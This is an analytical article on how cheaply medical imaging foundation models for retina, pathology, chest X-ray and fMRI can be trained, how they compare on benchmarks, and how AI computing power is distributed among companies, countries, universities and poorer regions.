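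Developers can enlarge a training run by adding data, parameters or computation. In language models, performance tends to improve along a smooth curve as all three increase, a pattern called a scaling law. Models trained on medical images may not follow this pattern as closely, because the collections are smaller and two retinal images look far more alike than photographs of a dog and a car.

### A retinal model trained in eight hours

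Engelmann and Bernabeu published RETFound-Green in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. They trained it on 75,000 photographs from three public collections, a twelfth of the number used for RETFound. The run took eight hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. They estimate that renting equivalent computing power would cost $24.30, which they round up to "less than $100". At the same prices, they estimate that training would cost about $10,000 for RETFound and $14,000 for DERETFound.

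RETFound learned by reconstructing hidden squares of a photograph pixel by pixel. Engelmann and Bernabeu argue that this suits everyday photographs better than retinal ones, where a few tiny spots can separate a diseased eye from a healthy one. Even when a hidden square probably contains small lesions, the rest of the photograph doesn't show exactly where they are. The prediction with the lowest average error is therefore a blend of all the possibilities, which looks like a smooth patch of ordinary retina. As a result, learning to recognize that lesions are likely barely reduces the network's error.

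Their alternative, Token Reconstruction, replaces the pixels with a more abstract description of each square. It works as follows:

1. Take two copies of a network that has already learned from everyday photographs, and freeze one so that its weights never change.
2. Give the frozen copy a clean retinal photograph. It divides the photograph into 784 squares and produces a token, a list of 384 numbers, for each.
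3. Damage the same photograph by adding random noise to its pixels and replacing up to a third of its squares with a placeholder.
4. Give the damaged photograph to the second copy, which produces its own tokens.
5. Adjust the second copy's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sets of tokens.

To match the frozen copy, the second copy has to infer the missing squares from the rest of the retina. Lesions in one place make lesions elsewhere more likely, and the optic disc has a predictable position. Unlike an average of many pictures of lesions, an average of many descriptions of them should still indicate lesions. Engelmann and Bernabeu offer this explanation as a conjecture.

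Most of the saving comes from processing fewer images. RETFound-Green's collection was a twelfth the size of RETFound's, and training went through it 120 times instead of 800. Counting repeats, it processed 9 million images, about an eightieth of RETFound's total. Engelmann and Bernabeu also credit the smaller network and the lack of a decoder for the total saving of about 400 times. They report that they did not tune the method, so the price probably doesn't leave out a long series of trial runs.

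They compared the three eye models on six datasets: one of premature infants in China, a varied collection from Brazil, two of diabetic retinopathy from India and France, and two covering many diseases. In most tests they left each encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its embeddings. The table shows the number of comparisons in which one model was significantly better than both others.

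| Test | RETFound | DERETFound | RETFound-Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all six datasets | 7 | 11 | 36 |
| Embeddings reduced to two numbers, premature infants | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Embeddings reduced to two numbers, Indian diabetic patients | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, classifier trained in one country and tested in another | 6 | 17 | 41 |

RETFound-Green also won most often on diabetic retinopathy alone, although RETFound was pretrained on the most images of that disease. None of the three models was pretrained on images of the infants' disease, retinopathy of prematurity.

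The number of wins exaggerates the difference between the models. Engelmann and Bernabeu resampled each test set 100 times and applied a significance test to the 100 pairs of scores. The resamples all come from the same patients, so they are not independent evidence, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The wins show which model usually scored higher, but they are weak evidence of how much better it would be on new patients.

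Engelmann and Bernabeu also tested RETFound under the conditions most favorable to it. They compared versions that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned for particular datasets with RETFound-Green, to which they added only a small classifier. RETFound-Green did better in four comparisons and worse in three on the French diabetic photographs, and better in five and worse in four on one of the collections of many diseases. On the other collection, each model did better in two. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the classifier had 385 parameters, while fine-tuning RETFound had adjusted 303 million.

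The evidence therefore supports the claim that the two models perform about equally more strongly than the claim that RETFound-Green is better, and Engelmann and Bernabeu treat equality as their main finding. They note that no dataset came from Africa and that they did not test predictions of how a disease will progress. The comparison also left out the linked hospital records that Zhou and colleagues had used to test predictions of heart failure and stroke, so RETFound may still be better at those predictions. RETFound-Green uses larger photographs, 392 pixels across instead of 224, which could help it detect small lesions. A version trained at 224 pixels also did well, so resolution can't fully explain its performance.

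### Pathology models from 12,000 slides

In pathology, Kaiko.AI trained Midnight-12k on 12,000 public slides, while Virchow2's developers used 3.1 million. Karasikov and colleagues tested both models on 13 tasks, where Midnight-12k averaged 0.763 and Virchow2 averaged 0.766. UNI-2, a Harvard-affiliated model trained on 350,000 slides, averaged 0.776. For its best model, Kaiko.AI added 80,000 hospital slides and further training on larger images, and that model averaged 0.778.

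Sophont, a company, then repeated the 12,000-slide experiment for less. Its model, OpenMidnight, trained for 83 hours on eight H100s, or 667 GPU hours, a sixteenth of what Midnight took. Sophont prices this at about $1,600, which is what someone else would pay to rent the GPUs; another company, FAL AI, donated the computing. Sophont has a commercial interest in the result because it invites hospitals and life-science firms to ask about using its models.

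The table gives Sophont's scores, with those of DINOv2 before any training on tissue. The last row combines balanced accuracy for diagnosis, overlap for outlining cells, and correlation for gene activity.

| Test | OpenMidnight | UNI-2 | Virchow2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCam, breast cancer spread, 20 labelled tiles | 0.790 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.719 |
| PCam, all labelled tiles | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.874 |
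| Cam16, breast cancer spread, whole slides | 0.946 | 0.868 | 0.865 | 0.507 |
| BACH, breast | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.725 |
| BRACS, breast | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.624 | 0.583 |
| BreakHis, breast | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.823 | 0.832 |
| CRC-100K, bowel | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| MHIST, bowel | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Gleason, prostate | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.744 |
| Panda, prostate, whole slides | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.656 | 0.382 |
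| CoNSeP, outlining bowel cells | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.639 | 0.564 |
| MoNuSAC, outlining cells in several organs | 0.655 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| HEST, predicting gene activity | 0.390 | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.342 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.668 |

OpenMidnight has the highest average score, but it scores below UNI-2 on five tests (CRC-100K, Panda, HEST and both versions of PCam) and below Virchow2 on seven. Its worst result is on PCam with only 20 labelled tiles, where it trails UNI-2 by nearly ten points. That matters because learning from a few labels is one of the main reasons to use a foundation model.

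OpenMidnight's lead also depends on one exceptional score, 0.946 on Cam16. Without Cam16, its average falls to 0.761 and UNI-2's to 0.765. (Sophont's table lists the 0.946 under Cam16, but its text attributes it to BreakHis. Dropping BreakHis instead would also put UNI-2 ahead.) Sophont compared the models using one summary embedding per tile. When Karasikov and colleagues also included the average of the embeddings for the tile's smaller squares, UNI-2 reached 0.776, with an uncertainty of about 0.005, so these models are effectively tied.

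Training DINOv2 on 12,000 slides raised its average from 0.668 to 0.775 and improved its performance on Cam16 from chance level to good. Models trained on 30 to 250 times as many slides did no better on average. Training on tissue clearly matters, but most of the benefit on these tests came from the 12,000 slides, which anyone can download.

The collection can also be too small. When Karasikov and colleagues trained a full-size network on about a thousand of the 12,000 slides, it performed far worse, scoring 0.90 on PCam compared with 0.93 for Midnight-12k. They caution against concluding that small collections are always enough. They think current training methods waste much of what larger collections contain, so better methods could make larger collections more useful. Engelmann and Bernabeu similarly expect a larger RETFound-Green to perform better, but they lacked the computing power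 to test this.

Sophont has continued with the same approach. *OpenMidnight* (2026) describes version 1.1, which also uses public data and has open code and weights. Like its predecessor, it is a research model that nobody has validated for diagnosis.

### Whether the tests separate the models

Models can tie because they are equally good or because the test is poor. MHIST, a test on bowel growths, looks like a poor one, because DINOv2 scored higher on it than every pathology model in Sophont's table despite never having trained on tissue images. Sophont suspects that many public datasets are of low quality and that results on simple classification tasks are weak evidence of clinical usefulness. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports that scores on public tile tests have levelled off, but that models still differ in how well they predict molecular features of tumours.

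Many public tests also draw on the same archives as the training data, so a model may have seen the test images before. In *OpenPath*, Jun (2026) tested seven models on private liver cancer samples from Asan Medical Center in South Korea, which none of them had trained on. The task was to predict gene activity from the appearance of the tissue. UNI-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.301 with the measured values, OpenMidnight's 0.300 and Virchow2's 0.292. Jun's own model, OpenPath, came first with 0.323, but Jun had used the same samples to choose which version of it to release, which gave it an unfair advantage. That doesn't affect the comparison between the other three, so OpenMidnight still nearly matched UNI-2 on data that neither had seen, at least for one cancer at one hospital.

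*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader independent comparison of 19 models on 31 clinical tasks, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients. Performance rose with the size and variety of the pretraining collection in every comparison, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant. The two significant correlations were both for tasks involving the visible structure of tissue, where models trained on more patients or more types of tissue did better. With so few models to compare, a real effect of size could easily miss significance.

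The two best models overall were trained on different kinds of data. Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides, and CONCH on 1.17 million images paired with captions. BiomedCLIP did worse than both, although it was trained on 15 million such pairs, more than ten times as many as CONCH. Neidlinger and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data matters more than its volume. They attribute Virchow2's strength partly to its coverage of about 200 tissue types, compared with 20 to 30 for other models. In practice, though, variety is hard to separate from size, because a hospital usually has to collect many slides to get examples of 200 tissue types.

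Models trained on larger slide collections had a slight advantage on rare features. Neidlinger and colleagues looked separately at tumour characteristics that only 7% to 15% of patients had. Prov-GigaPath came first with an AUROC of 0.74, followed by Virchow with 0.73 and CONCH with 0.72. CONCH had beaten both over all 31 tasks. The pattern is weak, though, because Virchow2, trained on twice as many slides as Virchow, was not in the top three for rare features.

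Benchmarks from 2026 disagree about how much the amount of training data matters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaX*, compared pathology models on 161 tasks from 44 public datasets. Models trained on more slides generally had higher averages, but models with similar amounts of data differed widely. Their own model, DaX, which had trained on about 105,000 public slides, ranked first. They contrast their finding with an earlier clinical benchmark in which performance was not strongly linked to the amount of pretraining data. They suggest that averaging over more tasks made the relationship clearer, which is plausible because a small effect is easier to detect in 161 tasks than in a few.

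*Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Survival Prediction* (2026) found only modest gains from much larger training collections, and the confidence intervals of many of the leading models overlapped. Some small models matched or beat much larger ones. H0-mini, a small model, did well after distillation on just 6,000 slides.

Many pathology models confuse differences between laboratories with differences between tissues, and training on more slides also doesn't seem to fix this. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether models could recognise similar tissue across different sources. Pathology encoders trained on more than 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer. General language models that accept images, even the cheapest ones, did better than all of these encoders.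 For this task, a hospital might do better to pay for a general model than to train a larger pathology model, but it would then rely on companies whose training runs are far larger than any in medicine.

### Where more data has helped

The most direct evidence for scale comes from chest X-rays. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued training two models that Microsoft had already released, using X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They used 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million images. The models were MedImageInsight, which learns by matching images with radiologists' reports, and RAD-DINO, which learns from images alone.

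They scored the models by AUPRC, which measures how well a model finds the true cases without raising false alarms. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the share of patients who have the finding, so rare findings tend to have low scores. The table shows scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for MedImageInsight as released and after training on all 3.5 million images.

| Finding | Share of X-rays | As released | After 3.5 million X-rays |
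|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 10.4% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Enlarged heart | 10.2% | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Collapsed lung | 2.6% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Enlarged pulmonary artery | 0.6% | 28.3 | 32.1 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| Average of all 20 categories | | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The average does not show that most of the benefit was in less common findings. Several of these improved by four to seven points, while common findings, which the released model already detected well, improved by about one. A benchmark made up mostly of common diseases would therefore understate the value of more data.

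The average gain followed a power law:

score = a × (number of images)^k

For MedImageInsight, the exponent k was 0.012, so ten times as many images multiplied the score by 10^0.012, or about 1.028. At a score of 50, this adds 1.4 points. For RAD-DINO, k was 0.004, and the same increase in images would add less than half a point. Scores keep rising with more data, but each similar gain requires ten times as many X-rays as the last.

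Ilse and colleagues also found that small collections could be worthwhile. MedImageInsight retrained on 30,000 Mayo images detected rib fractures better than the released version. With 100,000 images, its average score and RAD-DINO's performance on tubes and catheters both improved significantly. For writing whole reports, the retrained encoders beat the released ones on a measure of clinical accuracy only with a million images or more.

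Training on 30,000 images took 20 minutes on 32 H100s, and training on 3.5 million took nearly 41 hours. These runs used about 11 and 1,307 GPU hours, which would cost about $26 and $3,300 at $2.50 per GPU hour. Many research groups could pay for the largest run, but few have 3.5 million X-rays with reports.

Two features of the study complicate its case for scale. The larger collections received more training time as well as more images, so the gains can't be attributed to data alone. The main tests also used Mayo patients, and a model trained on Mayo X-rays may simply have adapted to Mayo's scanners and reporting habits. On VinDR, a separate public collection of 9,000 X-rays, MedImageInsight's score rose from 52.0 to 58.9, but RAD-DINO's fell from 60.2 to 57.7. Ilse and colleagues attribute the odd results to the collection's small size and its differences from the training data. That is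 reasonable, but the results could equally mean that training on more data from one institution may not help patients at another.

Results from other kinds of medical data are mixed too. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a larger collection of brain scans improved AUROC by 1.3%, and that enlarging the network from 121 million to 429 million parameters improved AUROC by 1.5% on hospital data and 1.9% on public data. In ultrasound, *UltraBench 2* (2026) found that more parameters alone did not improve performance. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) cites a benchmark of heart recordings in which models with a few million parameters matched or beat much larger ones.

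The benefit of size is clearer in text. *Medmarks* (2026), a benchmark of language models on medical tasks, found that larger models usually did better. On two easy tests of reading patient records, large models scored 0.87 and the smallest scored 0.57 to 0.70. On the hardest questions, large models scored 0.29, about twice the smallest models' 0.15. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for models trained on patients' medical histories. These results suggest that medicine as a whole follows the usual pattern of improvement with scale, though they don't transfer directly to images.

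Developers also can't rely on small experiments to predict whether a large one will be worth the money. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results for language models and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. A medical group that extrapolates from a few cheap runs may therefore misjudge how much it would gain by spending more.

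### Spending a fixed budget on brain scans

Most comparisons of released models change the data, the network and the training method all at once. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, from September 2026, kept the training method fixed while varying the dataset from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings and the network from about 2 million to 92 million parameters. The recordings came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers then tested the encoders, without further training, on 12 tasks, including predicting age and recognising autism and Alzheimer's disease.

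Models trained with more computation generally performed better, but models trained with similar amounts could perform quite differently. Large networks gained more from additional recordings than small ones did, and this difference grew as training went on, so training a large network on few recordings was a poor use of money.

The researchers also asked whether a group with a fixed amount of computation should choose more recordings or a larger network. More recordings was the better choice on eight of the 12 tasks, and the other four were inconclusive. This was mainly because larger networks tended to score lower at equal computation on all eight tasks. The estimated gains from extra recordings were small and, on one task, slightly negative. A larger network uses more computation for each recording, so it gets less training for the same total computation.

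They used five of the tasks to choose the best combination of data, network size and training time for each of two budgets. They then used other datasets to compare the two chosen models, both called NeuroJEPA, with six released models. The table shows five of these eight models, with computation in units of 10^18 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining computation | Alzheimer's disease, accuracy | Age, correlation with true age |
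|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, larger version | 111 million | 207 | 76.4% | 0.50 |
| BrainHarmonix-F | 85 million | 111 | 69.8% | 0.39 |
| Brain-Semantoks | 129 million | 0.18 | 67.1% | 0.53 |
| NeuroJEPA, smaller | 2.7 million | 0.13 | 71.1% | 0.67 |
| NeuroJEPA, larger | 10.4 million | 2.0 | 67.1% | 0.76 |

The larger NeuroJEPA had the highest average score over six tasks and used about a hundredth of BrainLM's computation, though three of the released models used even less. BrainLM was best at recognising Alzheimer's disease, but each test involved only about 46 people, so its nine-point lead over the larger NeuroJEPA amounts to about four people.

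The study that found these small models took 10,347 GPU hours in total, mostly on A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. At $1.25 an hour, that costs about $13,000. Other groups with similar data can now use the findings without paying for the search. The researchers warn against extrapolating far beyond the sizes they tested, and they studied only one training method.

### What the cheap models inherit

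RETFound-Green and OpenMidnight both started from DINOv2's weights, so their training costs exclude what Meta spent on DINOv2. DINOv2's final run would cost about 17 times as much as OpenMidnight's, and the whole DINOv2 project would cost about $6 million. RETFound-Green started from a small version of DINOv2 that Meta had distilled from the large one. RETFound-Green's training run would cost about $8 at $1.25 per A100 hour.

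RETFound-Green uses DINOv2 both as its starting point and as the source of its training targets. In Token Reconstruction, one copy of the network learns to match the descriptions produced by the frozen copy, so the method needs a network that another method has already trained to produce useful descriptions. Engelmann and Bernabeu leave to future work how much the choice of starting network matters. Some of RETFound-Green's advantage over RETFound, which began with different weights, may therefore come from DINOv2 and not from the new method.

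Pathology developers could start from random weights, but they would probably need more computing power. Sophont suspects that starting from DINOv2 made training faster and more efficient, although it gives no measurement of the saving. The download page for Sophont's *OpenMidnight* lists Meta's DINOv2 weights as the model's starting point. Midnight and OpenPath started from the same weights, and DaX started from DINOv3. H0-mini needed only 6,000 slides because it learned by copying a larger model that had trained on many more.

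A hospital can download DINOv2 for free, so the cost of the original training matters little to it. One large training run on everyday photographs can provide the starting point for models of eyes, tissue and other images, which medical groups can then adapt for a few dollars or a few thousand. Because these groups start from a model that has already had a large training run, their low costs aren't evidence that good medical models can do without one. For common diagnoses, though, a group with enough labelled slides may not need a foundation model at all, as the prostate study by Mulliqi and colleagues found.

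This arrangement works only while companies keep releasing strong general models on terms that medical researchers can accept. DINOv2's licence allows others to modify the model and use it commercially. For OpenPath, Jun wanted a technique from DINOv3 that stops fine detail from deteriorating in long training runs, but regarded DINOv3's licence as non-commercial. Jun therefore implemented the technique from its mathematical description to avoid using Meta's code.

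## Who owns the computing power

Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated both shares from chip sales and other records up to the end of 2025. Researchers call the gap between such companies and everyone else the compute divide. Many medical models start from weights that Meta trained and released.

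### Companies, governments and universities

Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100s by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much work Google's chips can do.

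Organisations can use chips without owning them. All of the five except Meta rent computing power to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 20 million had been sold in total. Hospitals and universities can rent from the same suppliers, so concentrated ownership doesn't by itself shut them out, but it does leave them dependent on a few companies' prices and terms.

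Governments and universities used to own most of the large machines. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than 500 installations and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while company clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. In May 2025 the most powerful known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons, so medical researchers can't count on using much of it.

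Neither dataset gives a separate figure for universities. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most would fall into the "Other" group, which holds a significant minority of the chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their records cover only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. They consider the overall distribution broadly representative. But governments tend to announce their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the true public share in 2025 may well have been less than a fifth.

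### Which countries have it

About three-quarters of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues recorded was in the United States in May 2025, and 15% was in China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total. Pilz and colleagues looked at where a sample of large clusters was located, while Epoch AI estimated who had bought the leading chips sold in recent years. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Adding that many chips would raise the Chinese share only slightly, because 5% of the world total is already equivalent to about a million H100s.

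Europe has much less computing power than its wealth would suggest. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic.

Researchers at the University of Oxford instead recorded where customers could rent AI chips, by checking the websites of nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe at the end of 2024. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 cloud regions, or groups of linked data centres, with AI chips. The regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The European Union had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

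Europe's position looks much weaker when the regions are counted by operator instead of location. Using the same data, The New York Times reported in 2025 that US companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six (reprinted in the NZ Herald).

The Oxford method doesn't measure how much computing power a region has. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that cloud companies' websites show which chips are available in a place but not how many, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with 100,000. The method also covers only public clouds, so it misses university and government machines. Argentina and Morocco have no AI region in the Oxford data, yet both had a machine on the 2025 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

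The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now collects similar data automatically, but it has not yet added Huawei, CoreWeave or Oracle. Oracle is one of the five largest owners of AI chips and plans to open one cloud region in Kenya and two in Morocco. S&P Global (2026) describes these as the first public cloud regions in Africa outside South Africa. They would not appear in the data until the OECD adds Oracle.

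A country with only modest chips may still have enough computing power for some medical work. The OECD classes the T4 chip as able to run models but not to train or fine-tune them, but Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound on a single T4. The OECD's categories suit large language models better than the small jobs many clinics would want to do.

### From the largest data centre to a university server

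DINOv3's final training run would be a tiny job for the largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the power capacity of the computing hardware at SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts (MW). At full capacity, the site would use as much electricity as that run in about three minutes:

47 MWh ÷ 946 MW = 0.05 hours

Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1,246 MW. This makes the site the largest Epoch AI knows of and reduces the time to a little over two minutes. These times are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and data centres rarely run at full capacity.

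One training run can't make good use of a million chips at once, so nobody could train DINOv3 in three minutes. But a large data centre can run many experiments at the same time, and experiments took up most of the project. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents, which could supply the whole project's 9 million GPU hours in about six hours.

University researchers typically have one to eight GPUs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions about the GPUs they could use for a single project. Most could use four for days. The better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A professor at a small US college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a researcher in Switzerland expected the country's universities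 to share 10,000 H100s.

Researchers can't always use the GPUs their institution has. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn, and others complained of longer queues before conference deadlines. At 41% of the respondents' institutions, researchers could not spread a job across several servers, so each job was limited to the GPUs in one machine.

The survey is small. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers who were unhappy with their equipment may have been more likely to answer. The respondents were AI researchers, most of them doctoral students, and a hospital department that does AI research on the side could easily have less computing power. The answers date from April 2024, and H100s have probably become more common in universities since.

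Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long training would take on such equipment. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained in three days on 64 GPUs. Repeating the run on four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 with better settings that don't change the training recipe. A vision transformer of about RETFound's size would take 14 days on four A100s, or 45 on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. The researchers extrapolated these times from a few training steps on random data, so the estimates don't allow for breakdowns or slow loading of images.

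The same calculation for the models in earlier sections gives the times below. The first column is for a server with eight H100s, which is better than what most of the survey's respondents had. The second is for four A100s, assuming an H100 is between 2.45 times (measured speed) and 3.2 times (peak speed) as fast as an A100.

| Training run | Eight H100s | Four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight (pathology) | 3.5 days | 17 to 22 days |
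| RETFound (retina) | 4 to 6 days | 28 days |
| MedImageInsight, retrained on 3.5 million X-rays | 7 days | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Midnight-12k (pathology) | 56 days | 9 to 12 months |
| DINOv3, final run | 320 days | 4 to 6 years |
| DINOv3, whole project | 128 years | more than 600 years |

A university group with eight H100s to itself could train OpenMidnight over a long weekend and repeat the run several times if something went wrong. It could also train Midnight-12k, but that would take two months, and few departments would let one project occupy the server for that long. If the group needed as many trials as the Olmo 3 team did, the project would take more than ten months.

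DINOv3 is out of reach because the group would have to wait 320 days for one result, and by then Meta or a competitor might have released something better. The network is not too large for the machine. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, slightly more than DINOv3 has, would not train on a single A100 but would train on two.

### Who trained the medical models

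Companies, universities and partnerships between hospitals and companies have all trained important medical imaging models.

| Type of developer | Model | Developer | Images | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Midnight-12k | Kaiko.AI | Public slides | 32 H100s |
| Company | OpenMidnight | Sophont | Public slides | Eight H100s, donated by FAL AI |
| Company | H-optimus-1 | Bioptimus | Slides from over 800,000 patients | Partly a French public supercomputer |
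| Partnership | Prov-GigaPath | Microsoft, Providence and the University of Washington | Providence's slides | 64 A100s for the slide encoder |
| Partnership | MedImageInsight, retrained | Microsoft and Mayo Clinic | Mayo's X-rays | 32 H100s |
| University and hospital | RETFound | University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital | Mostly Moorfields photographs | Eight A100s on Google Cloud |
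| University | RETFound-Green | University of Edinburgh | Public photographs | One gaming card |

Other models fit the same three groups. Virchow2 came from an arrangement between the pathology company Paige, Microsoft, and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which supplied slides. UNI-2 came from a Harvard-affiliated laboratory.

These developers differ more in their access to images than in their access to GPUs. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can rent enough computing power for RETFound's final run, but very few institutions have eye records like those of Moorfields. Sophont and the Edinburgh group didn't need private records because they used public images and started from Meta's weights.

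Providence supplied the slides and their pathology reports, and Microsoft, one of the largest owners of AI chips, had the computing power that Providence lacked. Training the tile encoder would probably take 50 to 200 days on eight H100s, judging by the speed of similar models. A hospital could rent that much computing power, but it would also need engineers who could run it. Microsoft and its partners released the finished model, so other hospitals could download the weights without access to Providence's slides.

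Mayo Clinic worked with Microsoft on the chest X-ray study by Ilse and colleagues. In July 2025 it announced that it had installed a cluster of its own, an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD, for work that includes pathology models. The SuperPOD comes ready-made and uses chips from the generation after the H100. With its own cluster, a hospital can train on patient images without sending them to a cloud company. Few hospitals could justify the purchase, because a cluster is good value only if enough projects keep it busy.

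Patient data and computing power tend to be concentrated in the same institutions, partly because both depend on an institution's money and size. A hospital network with millions of images usually has a digital archive, a research office that can negotiate access to it, and staff who can prepare the data. It is also more likely to have enough projects to keep a GPU server in use. A small hospital may have neither enough images to train a model nor enough work for the hardware.

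Large image collections are also hard to move. If each of Providence's 171,189 slides takes up one gigabyte, sending them all would take 16 days over a one-gigabit connection and more than two years over a 20-megabit connection. Under privacy law, a hospital also needs a legal basis and a secure place to put the data before it can send anything. It is often simpler to bring the computing to the images, by buying a cluster or contracting with a cloud company that already meets the hospital's security requirements.

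Companies looking for data also have good reason to choose large partners. One contract with a network the size of Providence can provide more slides than dozens of contracts with small hospitals, with less legal work. The resulting model then helps the network attract researchers, grants and more partners. This pattern favours institutions that are already strong, although good models have also been trained on public images.

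### Researchers in poorer countries

High-income countries had 97% of the computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Compute*. Low- and middle-income countries other than China had 1%, though they have 65% of the world's population. The list of these supercomputers understates China's capacity, and many of the machines on it do no AI work, but neither problem could explain a gap this large.

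The World Bank also points out that computing power is easier to trade across borders than most other things AI requires. A researcher in Nairobi can rent an H100 in Texas. How much this makes up for the lack of local machines depends on price, the electricity supply, the internet connection and the rules on patient data.

GPUs cost about the same everywhere, so they are much less affordable where incomes are low. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, which implies a price of about $1,500, so the GPU must be something like a gaming card. An H100 at $25,000 would cost more than 12 times Kenya's GDP per person. However, a gaming card was enough to train RETFound-Green.

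*Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) analysed 11,000 users of Zindi, an African network of data scientists. Of these users, 1% had GPUs on site and another 4% paid for cloud GPUs. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google's free Colab service, which limits how much each person can use. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes investment in African computing. The 5% figure describes Zindi users, not medical researchers or African scientists in general.

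Most of those who paid for cloud GPUs could afford about $1,000 a month, which Tsado and Lee say buys roughly two hours a day on an A100. That implies a price of nearly $17 an hour, far too high for one chip. $1,000 would pay for one A100 for about eight hours a day at the AWS rate for an eight-GPU machine, or around the clock at $1.25 an hour. The World Bank seems to make a similar mistake in giving $98 an hour as the AWS price of a machine with an H100, since AWS has charged about that much for eight. A budget of $1,000 a month is small, but over three and a half months it would cover RETFound's final run at $1.25 an hour.

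**Imports and purchasing.** Korir, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa*, analysed survey responses from 67 institutions, most of which work on health, climate or both. GPUs were among their weakest areas, and the institutions reported import restrictions, high purchase costs and administrative delays. Their overall readiness averaged 1.2 on a scale of 0 to 3. This average may not represent the whole continent, because the institutions rated themselves and the Science for Africa Foundation ran the survey through its own mailing lists and professional networks. GSMA reports that Ethiopia charges high import taxes on hardware.

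The World Bank reports that electricity in many developing countries is unreliable or too expensive for data centres to run efficiently. For a small GPU server, interruptions matter more than the price per kilowatt-hour, because the hardware costs far more than the power. Under the earlier assumptions for a $300,000 server, hardware costs $1.07 per GPU hour if the machine runs continuously. If power cuts stop it for six hours a day, that rises to $1.43, and each cut also loses any unsaved work.

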